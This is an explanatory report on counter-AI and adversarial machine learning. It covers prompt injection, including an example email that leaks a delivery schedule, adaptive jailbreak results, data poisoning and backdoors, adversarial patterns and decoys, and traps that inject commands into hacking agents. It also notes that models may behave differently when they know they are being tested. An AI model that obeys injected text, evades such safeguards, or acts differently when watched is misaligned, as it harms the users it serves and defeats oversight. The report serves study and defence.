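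An attacker can sometimes reconstruct a training example. The Software Engineering Institute describes an attack on a face-recognition model that starts from random noise and repeatedly alters it to raise the model's confidence that the image shows a particular person. The noise eventually becomes a face. In tests, human observers matched these faces to the right person more than 80 per cent of the time. Language models can memorise passages word for word and sometimes complete one if the attacker supplies the beginning. Larger models are more prone to this.

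The main defence is differential privacy, a way of training that puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record from the finished model. It usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. It also protects only the training data, so an attacker can still copy the model.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its owner's instructions, the user's request and any documents it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between commands and data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form meant for data.

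Suppose a supply officer asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's emails from contractors. One email contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward next week's delivery schedule to an outside address. If the assistant treats the sentence as an instruction, the schedule leaks. The sender didn't have to break into the army's computers or know anything about the model's weights. A different sentence could make the summary false, which damages integrity, or set the assistant an endless task, which damages availability. An injected instruction could also tell the assistant to send the malicious email to everyone in the officer's address book.

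In these examples a third party attacks the user. The user can also be the attacker. In a jailbreak, for example, a user words a request so that a chatbot ignores its owner's restrictions. Both kinds of attack matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can run programs and send messages as well as write text.

### How defences fare against attackers who adapt

Many published defences have failed soon after somebody seriously tried to break them. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers designed each attack for a particular defence. The attacks in one study bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images, and those in the other bypassed 13 defences against evasion. A defence can pass much more easily if it is tested only against old attacks that weren't designed to break it.

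*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The team instead used attackers that revised their attempts after seeing the results and had plenty of computing power. Some attackers were programs, and more than 500 people also took part in a competition.

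Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of them change the prompt to clarify which task the model should follow. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against these as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For one model trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Four of the defences were filters, which are separate models that screen text for attacks. Three of these failed over 90 per cent of the time and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time. On a set of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

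These figures are for a determined attacker with many attempts, so they don't mean that nine out of ten casual attacks get through. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Knowing how a defence worked also helped the attacker. One defence, which runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions, failed 76 per cent of the time against an attacker who didn't know how it worked and 95 per cent against one who did.

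Other tests had similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against injected instructions, each more than half the time. The most recent results are somewhat better for defenders. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used AI models to attack other AI models. The most robust defender, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, and 66 per cent when it could use its full budget. More capable attackers succeeded more often. The tests differ too much from those of 2025 for a direct comparison, but a failure rate of 13 per cent is still high for a system that handles secrets. An attacker with that chance of success against each of ten unrelated targets would have about a 75 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

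Defences outside the model look more promising. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried for hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it was the only defence that held, leaking nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits cases where the owner can say exactly what must not be revealed, but one that recognises a misleading summary would be harder to write.

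For agents, the equivalent is a program that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model outputs. It is less clear whether such programs can withstand an attacker who knows their rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as an open question and sets out a protocol, with 629 test cases, for answering it. Meanwhile, Vassilev and colleagues advise assuming that prompt injection may succeed against a model exposed to untrusted text, and limiting what that model can reach.

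### What counter-AI adds

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how models fail and how to make them fail less. Counter-AI, as US law defines it, uses part of this knowledge against somebody's system. A researcher may be satisfied with an attack that fools a model on most of 1,000 test images, but an opposing army needs a pattern that gets particular trucks past a particular camera, even if it would fool no other camera.

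Counter-AI also requires learning about the target system. A researcher usually has the model or can query it thousands of times over the internet. For the soldiers, each query requires a truck on the road, so an attack that needs 1,000 queries is easy in the laboratory but close to impossible for them. They may not know which model the army uses, how sharp its pictures are or whether a person checks the labels. A captured camera or an engineer willing to talk could help them more than a better algorithm.

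Timing affects real attacks in ways that laboratory tests leave out. The enemy has to poison data before the army trains its model, perhaps years before any trucks move, and may never learn whether the army used the data. An evasion pattern needs much less lead time, but the next software update may make it useless. Testing the pattern on the real camera would show whether it still works, but might also reveal it to the army. Researchers generally publish a weakness so that others can repair it, whereas a military attacker has a reason to keep it secret until it is needed.

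The order of moves can also favour the defender. Nasr and colleagues let their attackers study a finished defence. Souly and colleagues note that in poisoning, the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. An army that suspects interference can retrain its model if it has data it trusts.

An operation can also target the hardware, sensors or people around the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers that run AI to ordinary cybersecurity. Kiribuchi and colleagues do include Rowhammer, a hardware attack in which a program reads certain parts of a computer's memory so rapidly that bits stored next to them change. If those bits belong to a model's weights, the model changes too. The enemy could also shine a laser into the camera's lens, or persuade the guard watching the screen to ignore it.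 Under the legal definition, bribing an engineer for the weights and using them to design a disguise would count as counter-AI, but blinding the camera or bombing the server probably would not.

Finally, the attacker needs authority to act. Researchers can attack their own models, or other people's with permission. Breaking into a foreign army's server to alter its training data is an operation against another state, so a government would need a legal basis for it and would have to decide to accept the risk. Even the patterned panel raises a legal question. The law of armed conflict permits camouflage but forbids soldiers to pose as civilians in order to kill or capture an enemy. A truck that looks military to people but "civilian" to a machine does not clearly fit either rule.

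## How well does counter-AI work against an opponent's AI?

Armies want to hide from an opponent's AI or mislead it. Owners of computer networks now want something similar, because some hackers use AI agents to break in. In both settings, people have proposed many methods but run far fewer tests, and when a trick works, it isn't always clear whether it deceived a machine or a person.

### The Chinese military's three targets

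The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, divides an enemy's AI into three targets: data, algorithms and computing power. According to Defense One, the newspaper PLA Daily argued in 2025 that attacking all three at once is the most reliable method.

An attack on data changes what the enemy's sensors record. For example, a crew can fit a vehicle with coatings and emitters that give it the radar image, heat and engine vibration of a different vehicle. An attack on algorithms exploits a weakness in how a system makes decisions. Some AI systems learn by maximising a numerical reward, and inputs that disrupt this reward can send the system on a fruitless search. An attack on computing power can be a missile strike on a data centre, or a flood of electromagnetic noise that ties up the enemy's computers.

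For the first kind, the attacker needs to know something about the enemy's sensors and to control its own vehicles. The second is harder because it depends on details of the enemy's software that the enemy will try to keep secret. To bomb a data centre, the attacker needs to know its location but nothing about AI.

Defense One also describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue Force shelled what it took to be the Red Force's artillery, then began moving its guns to avoid return fire. Exercise control then stopped the action and announced that Blue had lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander explained that Red had covered the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of real troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had mistaken them for real forces, and Blue had revealed its positions by firing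 at them.

This account comes from the commander who won, and it doesn't separate the AI's mistakes from those of the people using it. Decoy guns drew fire long before armies had AI, so Blue's gunners might have shelled them without it. The exercise suggests that AI-assisted targeting didn't protect Blue from decoys, but not that the decoys worked because of the AI.

The PLA expects its enemies to use deception too. One of its drone regiments has practised telling real targets from fake ones, and PLA Daily has called for war games in which commanders learn to overrule bad advice from their own AI. Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and camouflage meant to work against radar and heat sensors as well as cameras. Their sales material is evidence of demand, but not of how well the products work.

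### American and Australian proposals

The American programmes listed by Defense One are mainly defensive, such as a project at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to make models harder to deceive. More aggressive ideas appear in opinion articles. In C4ISRNET, Chuck de Caro, a former information-warfare researcher for the Pentagon, compares polluting a language model's data to dropping chaff, the strips of aluminium foil that blinded German radar in the Second World War. He suggests naming a new fighter aircraft after a celebrity, so that Chinese soldiers who search for it waste time on irrelevant pictures.

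The article's own examples weaken this idea. De Caro notes that a search for "Flying Prostitute" brings up the B-26, an American wartime bomber, so the strange nickname doesn't hide the aircraft. Polluting a model's training data has somewhat better support, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 documents. But they trained the models themselves, and the backdoor was a single simple behaviour triggered by a chosen phrase. Making a foreign military's model generally worse at recognising American weapons would be a much larger task.

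De Caro also proposes looking for flaws that Chinese software may have inherited from the way its developers communicate, exploiting Xi Jinping's impatience for results, and attacking chips with microwaves. Only the microwave attack would use existing weapons, which de Caro says have a range of about three miles. They would disable a drone's electronics whether or not the drone used AI.

A proposal by three people at the US Army Cyber Institute, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, is a better example of counter-AI. An army that expects an enemy to photograph its armoured vehicles could paint red stars on them in peacetime. The enemy's model would learn to associate the stars with armoured vehicles, and the army would remove them when war came. This would poison the model without access to the enemy's computers, because the enemy would collect the misleading data itself. The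 example is hypothetical, and the trick would fail if the enemy also had plenty of photographs of the vehicles without stars. The proposal also notes that the army could paint stars on civilian vehicles so that the enemy's model mistook them for combatants, which could get civilians killed.

Australia's proposals come from the essay in The Forge that recommends "hybrid counter-AI". A Data Desert is an area where Australia would jam sensors, send false signals and keep its own forces silent, so that an opponent's AI would have little reliable data. The government would also remove military doctrine and other useful information from the internet. Inverse Logic means behaving in ways a model wouldn't predict, for instance by flying drones that imitate flocks of birds or staging false fleet movements.

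The essay calls both methods "immediately actionable" but reports no test of either. A Data Desert shows the opponent where to look, because it jams a large patch of ocean. Inverse Logic may also become less effective with use, because the opponent can learn from each false movement. The essay warns that such tactics could damage allies' trust and make an opponent's AI behave more aggressively, but it concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks.

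### RAND's tests

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, tried out some of the attacks in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They imagined a US force, Blue, searching for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, radar and intercepted radio messages. Blue collects more data than people can check, so AI goes through it first and people review only what the AI flags. The enemy, Red, can't get into Blue's computers, so it has to change its own vehicles and signals instead.

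The team first measured how much Red gains from knowing about Blue's model. They trained a simple model to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cars and dogs, and attacked it with the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which shifts every pixel slightly. The model was right 73 per cent of the time on unaltered photographs. When Red had a full copy of the model, accuracy fell to 8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. When Red knew neither the model's design nor its training data and had to build a proxy, accuracy still fell to 18 per cent.

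Lack of knowledge therefore set the attacker back by only ten percentage points. This fits poorly with the report's main conclusion, which lists "high knowledge requirements" among the reasons such attacks are impractical. As one explanation, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the photographs were all very similar, so Red's proxy may have closely resembled Blue's model. A real enemy would have more trouble finding suitable photographs. The test also let Red alter every pixel directly, which is impossible for someone who can only paint a truck.

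In the second test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patterns to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three models that would analyse the film. When the team added the patterns to the images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions sometimes caused errors in the models' output, such as detecting the Jeep as two objects. But above about 100 feet the camera could not resolve the patterns, and the effect disappeared.

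Military surveillance aircraft fly far higher than that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against them, which rules out using one on moving vehicles. They also calculate that even a pattern that fooled the model in 99 per cent of video frames would not hide a truck for long. At 30 frames a second, the model would still identify the truck correctly about every 3.3 seconds, and software could join these detections into a track.

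That calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames look much alike, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in many in a row, and the gaps between sightings could be much longer. The finding about height also matters less for small attack drones. They come close to their targets, so a pattern that is useless against an aircraft at 25,000 feet might still mislead a drone in the last seconds of its approach.

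For radar, the team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that produce a bright spot in a radar image. They scored the model from 0 to 100 on how well it found and identified vehicles. Placing a reflector on each vehicle lowered the score from 57 to 32, but scattering reflectors at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised its score back to 56. A conventional program or a human analyst can also easily find the bright spots, so they might attract attention to the vehicles.

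The last test compared a computed attack with cruder methods. Red wanted to disguise its radio messages so that Blue's software could not identify the speaker but a person on Red's side could still understand them. The researchers altered Mandarin recordings in four ways and measured how often the software named the right speaker.

| Change to the recording | Speaker identified correctly |
|---|---|
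| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

A recording's sampling rate is the number of measurements of the sound it stores each second. Cutting the rate by only 10 per cent made identification much worse, but listeners didn't notice the change. Added static and a lower sampling rate both did more damage than the computed attack, while a lower volume did slightly less. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers used an attack designed to fool speech-to-text software against software that recognises speakers. Against speech-to-text software, the attack can succeed every time, making a program transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". It failed when the team sent the recording by radio, because the added noise spoiled it. Newer attacks have worked through the air in quiet laboratories.

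Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies. They could not reproduce some of the published attacks, and they suspect that the original researchers had picked their best examples. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that, for someone who already has access to the computers, ordinary hacking is often more practical than a mathematical attack. The Dakota Digital Academy describes a civilian example, a sweater with a computed pattern that hides its wearer from object-recognition software, but generally only in controlled settings.

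The RAND team's main recommended defence is to combine several sensors, since a printed pattern has no effect on radar. They also give an example of this approach failing. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a camera, radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it never detected that she was crossing the car's path. Nobody had attacked the car, but an attacker could try to cause the same errors.

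The study covered only ways of making an AI system miss something, not decoys, so the doubts it raised don't apply to tricks like the one at Zhurihe.

### Disguises and decoys in the field

The clearest case of soldiers fooling an AI system comes from a test by the US agency DARPA, which had developed a detector to warn a squad of approaching people. DARPA trained it for six days on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected. Hauptman (2023) reports in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* that all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

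The detector had learned to recognise people walking, but not people somersaulting or hiding under boxes. The Marines had no access to the model and did no computation, but they knew how the detector had been trained because they had been there. The story comes from a DARPA official and appears in a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Scharre told Hauptman that the result did not reflect what AI could do even in 2023. Six days of film of one squad is very little training data by current standards, and a better detector would probably not have missed all eight. A human guard might also have seen through some of the disguises, such as a moving box.

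The best-documented deceptions in Ukraine have fooled an opponent, but they do not show that an AI system made the mistake, because a person looking at a screen could have made it too. Kyiv Post reports that a Russian drone appeared to have found a Ukrainian rocket launcher hidden among trees, and that Russian forces destroyed it with an Iskander missile worth about $3 million. A Czech blogger says the launcher was inflatable. In January 2026, a Russian drone hit a full-size model of an F-16 fighter at a Ukrainian airfield, according to SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026), and the Russian unit confirmed that the aircraft was a decoy.

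Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft on its airfields. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Business Insider in 2024 that these were probably meant to lure drones that recognise aircraft by shape. There is no known case of the outlines luring a drone.

Opinions differ on how realistic a decoy has to be. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues for cheap, medium-quality decoys, on the grounds that perfect ones cost too much and even a well-equipped enemy has limited time to examine each target. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an advanced algorithm would immediately rule out a plain inflatable F-35. A convincing decoy, in this view, also has to imitate an aircraft's signals and the daily activity around it. Both could be right about different opponents, since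 a cheap drone with a camera provides much less data to compare than a satellite network that has monitored the same airfield for months.

### Tyres and stripes

In autumn 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid over their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare images from their sensors with stored pictures of targets, rather than to serve as crude armour, as some observers thought. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported this explanation, saying that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane.

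Moore's remark suggests that someone had probably tried the tyres on computer vision models, but Moore gave no figures and named no weapon that had missed because of them. A missile that matches images against a stored library also may not use a trained model. The evidence therefore supports the claim that tyres can affect some software, and a plausible account of what Russia intended, but it doesn't show that tyres have saved a bomber.

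Russian bombers remained vulnerable. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several airfields with small drones in Operation Spider's Web, and The Insider estimates that it put 12 to 14 strategic bombers out of service, at least temporarily. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine used AI to direct the drones to weak points on the aircraft, after training it on old Russian planes in museums. If those reports are right, an army can find training data for a target without getting near it. The raid doesn't show whether the tyres worked, because that would require comparing hits on similar aircraft with and without them.

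In 2026 Russia began painting bold stripes on military trucks. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 1 June 2026) reported that the paint appeared designed to confuse machine vision. "Dazzle" refers to the patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War. According to Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the stripes make a truck look unlike anything in a model's training pictures. Fog caused the same failure in the army's roadside camera, but here the enemy causes it on purpose.

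Humphreys expects any particular paint job to work only briefly, until the other side retrains its model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, also describes the effect as potential and short-lived. A specialist quoted by France 24 in June 2026 said that much depends on the drone's sensors, since paint that confuses a camera may not hide a warm engine from a thermal one. In July the laboratory noted in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that human operators were still flying the battlefield drones remotely. Those operators may find a truck with zebra stripes easier to spot than a green one.

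### How crude tricks compare with computed attacks

Crude tricks have worked better so far. They need little knowledge of the enemy's model, and many still work at distances and angles where a printed pattern fails. A good decoy also deceives people, so it keeps working if the enemy replaces its model or turns the AI off. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that an army with transmitters that can insert false objects into a radar image has no reason to limit itself to signals that would fool only the AI.

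The one real advantage of computed attacks is that people may not notice them. How much this matters depends on which images people review. In RAND's scenario, humans review only what the AI flags, so nobody looks at a truck that the AI has missed. The disguise can be as obvious as a cardboard box if it works on the AI. A decoy, however, is meant to be flagged, so a person will look at it. An attack that people can't see is also more valuable if they check samples of all the images, including those the AI didn't flag.

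The comparison is also incomplete because the computed attacks faced a harder test. RAND measured how much they reduced a model's accuracy, but most of the evidence for crude tricks is anecdotes about successes, and nobody has published a count of the decoys that the enemy ignored.

### Misleading an AI agent inside a network

Defending a computer network is a more promising setting for counter-AI, because the defender controls nearly everything the intruder sees. Sant-Miller traces this kind of deception to 1986, when the astronomer Clifford Stoll kept a hacker connected to a laboratory in California by creating a directory of fake defence documents. The same deception can work on an AI agent, because the agent plans each step from what it has just read, so one false item can affect every later step.

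Suppose an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network to steal patient records. On the first computer, it finds a file containing a password for a server named "records-backup". The hospital's security staff planted the file, and no employee has any reason to use the password, so when the agent tries it, the staff learn of the intrusion almost at once, with little risk of a false alarm. The password works, but the server is a decoy full of invented patient records. While the agent copies them, the staff can watch which tools it uses and cut off the computer where it started.

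Planted text can also give the agent orders, which is prompt injection used for defence. The decoy server might display a message telling any AI system that reads it to stop, or to write out the instructions it received from the hacker. Most defences against prompt injection have failed when attackers adapted to them. This puts companies that use agents at risk, but it helps network owners defend against a hacker's agent.

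False information, such as fake passwords, should remain useful for longer than injected commands. Developers are trying to train models to ignore commands in the material they read, and the strongest models already resist most of them. But an agent can't break into anything without relying on some of the passwords, file names and addresses it finds.

### Tests of traps for AI hackers

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced a system called Mantis, which uses both methods. Mantis runs decoy services with deliberate weaknesses, such as a file server that lets anyone log in. When an agent exploits the weakness, Mantis hides an instruction in the server's reply. In its passive form the instruction keeps the agent busy, for example by leading it through an endless series of false folders. In its active form it gets the agent to run a command that gives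 the defender control of the hacker's computer. Mantis was effective more than 95 per cent of the time in the paper's experiments with agents built on large language models.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), a USENIX Security conference paper, extended the approach. Its techniques hide real assets from an agent, detect the agent or stop its progress. They exploit common weaknesses of language models, such as limited memory and a tendency to accept text without verifying it.

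Booz Allen published a very similar figure in 2026. Sant-Miller reports that the company gave AI hacking systems two hours to attack a controlled network and counted how often they reached a goal, such as gaining full access or stealing data. The tests used several models and attack programs. The strongest set of traps reduced the attackers' success by more than 95 per cent compared with a network without traps. Booz Allen also says that traps which disrupted the model's reasoning affected more than two-thirds of the attackers' decisions.

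The Mantis figure is the share of attacks in which the defence worked, while Booz Allen's is a reduction from a starting point that Sant-Miller doesn't give. A 95 per cent reduction would leave 4 successes in 100 attempts if the agents had succeeded 80 times without traps, but only 1 if they had succeeded 20 times. Sant-Miller also doesn't give the number of attempts or name the models, so an outsider can't repeat the test or judge how much of the result was luck.

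Booz Allen sells Guile, a product based on these traps, and the figure appears in the article that introduces it. The company chose the test, the traps and which result to put first, though that doesn't make the figure false. The two-hour limit also favours the defender. A trap that wastes two hours counts as a complete success in the test, but a real hacker could leave the agent running for a week.

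Comparing the traps with no traps at all makes it hard to tell how much depends on fooling AI in particular. Suppose a network has 20 real servers and 20 decoys that look the same, and touching any decoy sets off an alarm. An intruder who tries five servers at random has only about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding every decoy:

(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) × (16/36) ≈ 0.024

With only 5 decoys the chance is about 29 per cent. The calculation is the same for a human hacker or an old-fashioned program, so decoys can greatly reduce it without exploiting any weakness of language models. Booz Allen found that coordinated traps worked better than simple decoys but didn't publish how much better, which a customer who already owns simple decoys would want to know.

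The results also come from attackers who, as far as the published accounts show, had not prepared for these traps. Someone who buys Guile, or reads the paper on Mantis, can practise against the traps and instruct an agent to treat anything that looks too easy as a possible trap. But an agent with that instruction will also avoid some real servers and spend longer checking the rest, so even traps that the attacker expects may slow an attack down.

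### Why success is hard to repeat or confirm

Armies usually know much less about an opponent's AI than network owners do. A network owner may not know which model an intruder uses, but can test traps in advance against the most popular models. The owner also decides what the intruder's agent will read, while an army cannot choose the height or angle from which the enemy views its trucks.

Updates can quickly remove the advantage gained by attacking an opponent's AI. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software fix could reach a military system within hours, although retraining the people who use it takes weeks and noticing the attack may take much longer. An attack may work only once if the enemy discovers it. Moore described the same problem for the army whose model is being fooled. If it needs six months to teach its model about tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the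 next day. The advantage goes to whoever can change faster, and repainting equipment is cheap. A hacker using an AI agent can react even faster by switching it to a different model between attempts.

Even the side that uses a trick may not know whether it worked. Suppose an army loses 5 of every 100 trucks to drones each month, then paints stripes on 100 trucks and loses 3 of them the next month. The drop could be chance, because the army would lose 3 or fewer in about one month out of four even if the paint did nothing. Weather, a shortage of drones or a change of route could also produce the same result. Network owners have better evidence, because their logs record every command that the agent ran on a decoy, but they can't tell from the logs whether a cautious agent noticed the traps and avoided them.

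Secrecy distorts what the public learns. An army that has found a reliable way to fool an enemy's AI will not announce it, and the enemy does not want to publicise its mistakes. Russia benefits if Ukraine merely believes that tyres fool its models and spends months retraining them. Companies can publish, but have a commercial reason to publish only good results. The public record may therefore omit the best methods and many failures.

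## How does counter-AI differ from AI safety and alignment?

Counter-AI succeeds when an AI system fails. AI security, AI safety and alignment all aim to prevent failures, but they address different causes of failure and use different standards for deciding whether a system is good enough.

| | Counter-AI | AI security | AI safety | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the harm start? | With the person attacking the system | With an attacker | With any fault, accident or attack that could cause serious harm | With a system that pursues the wrong aim |
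| Whose system is at stake? | Usually an opponent's | One's own | One's own, and anyone it could hurt | One's own, and anyone it could hurt |
| Does an opponent adapt? | Yes, the system's owner | Yes, the attacker | Often there is no opponent | Usually not, but a model may act differently in a test |
| What counts as success? | The system fails when the attacker needs it to | No attacker gets through | Harm is rare and mild enough to tolerate | The system does what its developers or users intend |
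| What evidence do people accept? | An attack that works on the real target | Failed attacks by people who know the defence | Test results and accident records | Behaviour when the system has a chance to misbehave |

### Causes and owners

Suppose a hospital uses a model to find tumours in X-rays. An intruder might alter the X-rays or copy patient records, and both would be counter-AI. A safety engineer worries about altered X-rays and about a faulty scanner that blurs them, because either could lead to a wrong diagnosis. A security engineer worries about both of the intruder's actions, even though copying records would not change any diagnosis, but leaves the faulty scanner to others. An alignment researcher asks whether the model has learned to find tumours or only to repeat what doctors wrote in old records.

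Ownership affects which remedies are available. The hospital can retrain its model, while the intruder can usually change only its inputs. Ownership also affects who is harmed. Theft of a model mainly hurts the company that owns it, but a driverless car can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to use it. Companies may therefore be more willing to pay for security than for safety, unless the law makes them liable for harm to others.

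### Two ways to draw the boundary

Lin and colleagues separate AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by what they protect, with safety protecting the outside world from the system and security protecting the system from malicious outsiders.

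The two definitions usually agree. Under both, a camera that fails in fog is a safety problem and theft of its weights is a security problem. They differ when an attack on a system injures somebody else. Suppose a hacker takes over a driverless car and runs down a pedestrian. For Qi and colleagues, this is both a security failure (the break-in) and a safety failure (the injury). Lin and colleagues also call such a crash a safety failure, but this doesn't fit their own definition, because the hacker intended the harm. The definition would work if "unintended" meant unintended by the developer, but it would then also cover most of the deliberate misuse that they want to put under security.

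The definition by Qi and colleagues is also incomplete, because it refers to "malicious external actors" and so leaves out an employee who poisons the training data. Lin and colleagues explicitly include insiders.

Intent can also be hard to establish. Qi and colleagues note that some people type hostile prompts into chatbots out of curiosity or for fun. If such a prompt produces something harmful, an investigator can't tell from the conversation log whether the user meant to attack the system.

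How serious a failure appears depends on whether it is judged as a safety problem or a security problem. Critics of jailbreak research say the bomb-making instructions people extract from chatbots are too crude to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that this is an argument about safety, and that from a security point of view the guardrail failed because an attacker got past it, even if the instructions were useless. They think such failures are worth studying now because the same weakness in a more capable model could lead to much more damage.

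Definitions also determine what governments fund and regulate. Qi and colleagues note that a safety programme at the US National Science Foundation excluded research on defending AI against adversaries, while DARPA funded such research separately. US regulators already required medical device makers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 they had to issue further guidance to make sure manufacturers considered hacking. If a government uses "safety" to cover both accidents and attacks, its officials may plan only for accidents.

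### How an opponent changes the arithmetic

Suppose the hospital's model fails on one input in 10,000, scattered at random. If the hospital takes 10,000 X-rays a year, it can expect about one failure a year, and may decide that a second opinion from a doctor makes the risk tolerable. Now suppose an attacker can make 10,000 independent tries. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

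or about 63 per cent.

The hospital's ordinary X-rays have the same 63 per cent chance of including at least one failure. After an ordinary X-ray causes a failure, the next one will probably be fine, but an attacker who finds an input that works can reuse it, which raises the failure rate from 0.01 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Qi and colleagues make the same point about a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times but that an attacker can trigger at will.

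Improvements also help less against an attacker than against accidents. If engineers halve the failure rate to one in 20,000, the hospital will have half as many accidents. The attacker's chance of success with 10,000 tries falls only to 39 per cent, and an attacker who makes 30,000 tries still has a 78 per cent chance, so the attack takes more tries but is still possible.

The calculation assumes that the tries are unrelated. An attacker who sends 10,000 versions of the same idea may fail every time for the same reason. But attackers can also do far better than random guessing, because they learn from each failure, and someone with the model's weights may be able to calculate an input that works. The owner can reduce an attacker's chances by limiting the number of tries, but this does not reduce accidents.

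Qi and colleagues express the difference as two mathematical goals. If θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and L for the loss, then the engineers choose θ as follows:

- **Safety:** minimise the average of L(θ, x) over the inputs they expect.
- **Security:** minimise the largest L(θ, x) that an attacker can cause.

This is a simplification, since safety engineers also plan for rare disasters that barely affect an average, but it explains why people judge defences so differently. A single attack that reliably gets through can discredit a security defence, even though the same defence may still prevent many accidents. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, reduces the harm it causes in ordinary use. Qi and colleagues object when critics cite jailbreaks as proof that such training is worthless, and would test it separately with ordinary users and against determined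 attackers.

### Why alignment needs different evidence

Accidents tend to happen at a fairly steady rate, so safety engineers can learn a lot from past records. Security engineers can learn less from such records because an attacker may try something new, so security specialists put more trust in tests where skilled people study a defence and then try to break it.

Neither method fully solves one problem in alignment, which is that a model may detect that it is in a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. A natural hazard such as fog doesn't change because a system is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, considers it much harder to test what a model will do when it has an opportunity to misbehave than to test what it can do.

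Alignment is closer to security than to ordinary safety engineering in that a good result may mean only that the testers did not find the conditions in which the system fails. For example, AISI found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. AISI called this encouraging, but it had tried only a limited number of situations and could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

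### Road signs and stolen weights under Warner's bills

The two Senate bills that define counter-AI would both have the standards agency NIST collect voluntary reports of safety incidents and security incidents, and keep the two kinds distinguishable.

In the 2024 bill by Warner and Tillis, a safety incident is an event that increases the risk that an AI system will cause physical or psychological harm, or endanger life, health, property or the environment. A security incident is an event that makes it easier for a third party to extract information about the system, or to manipulate it to subvert confidentiality, integrity or availability. Warner's 2026 bill requires the increase in risk to be material and no longer mentions psychological harm. For extraction, it also replaces "third party" with "unauthorized party", and for manipulation, it does not specify who does the manipulating. Under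 either bill, an event can be both a safety incident and a security incident.

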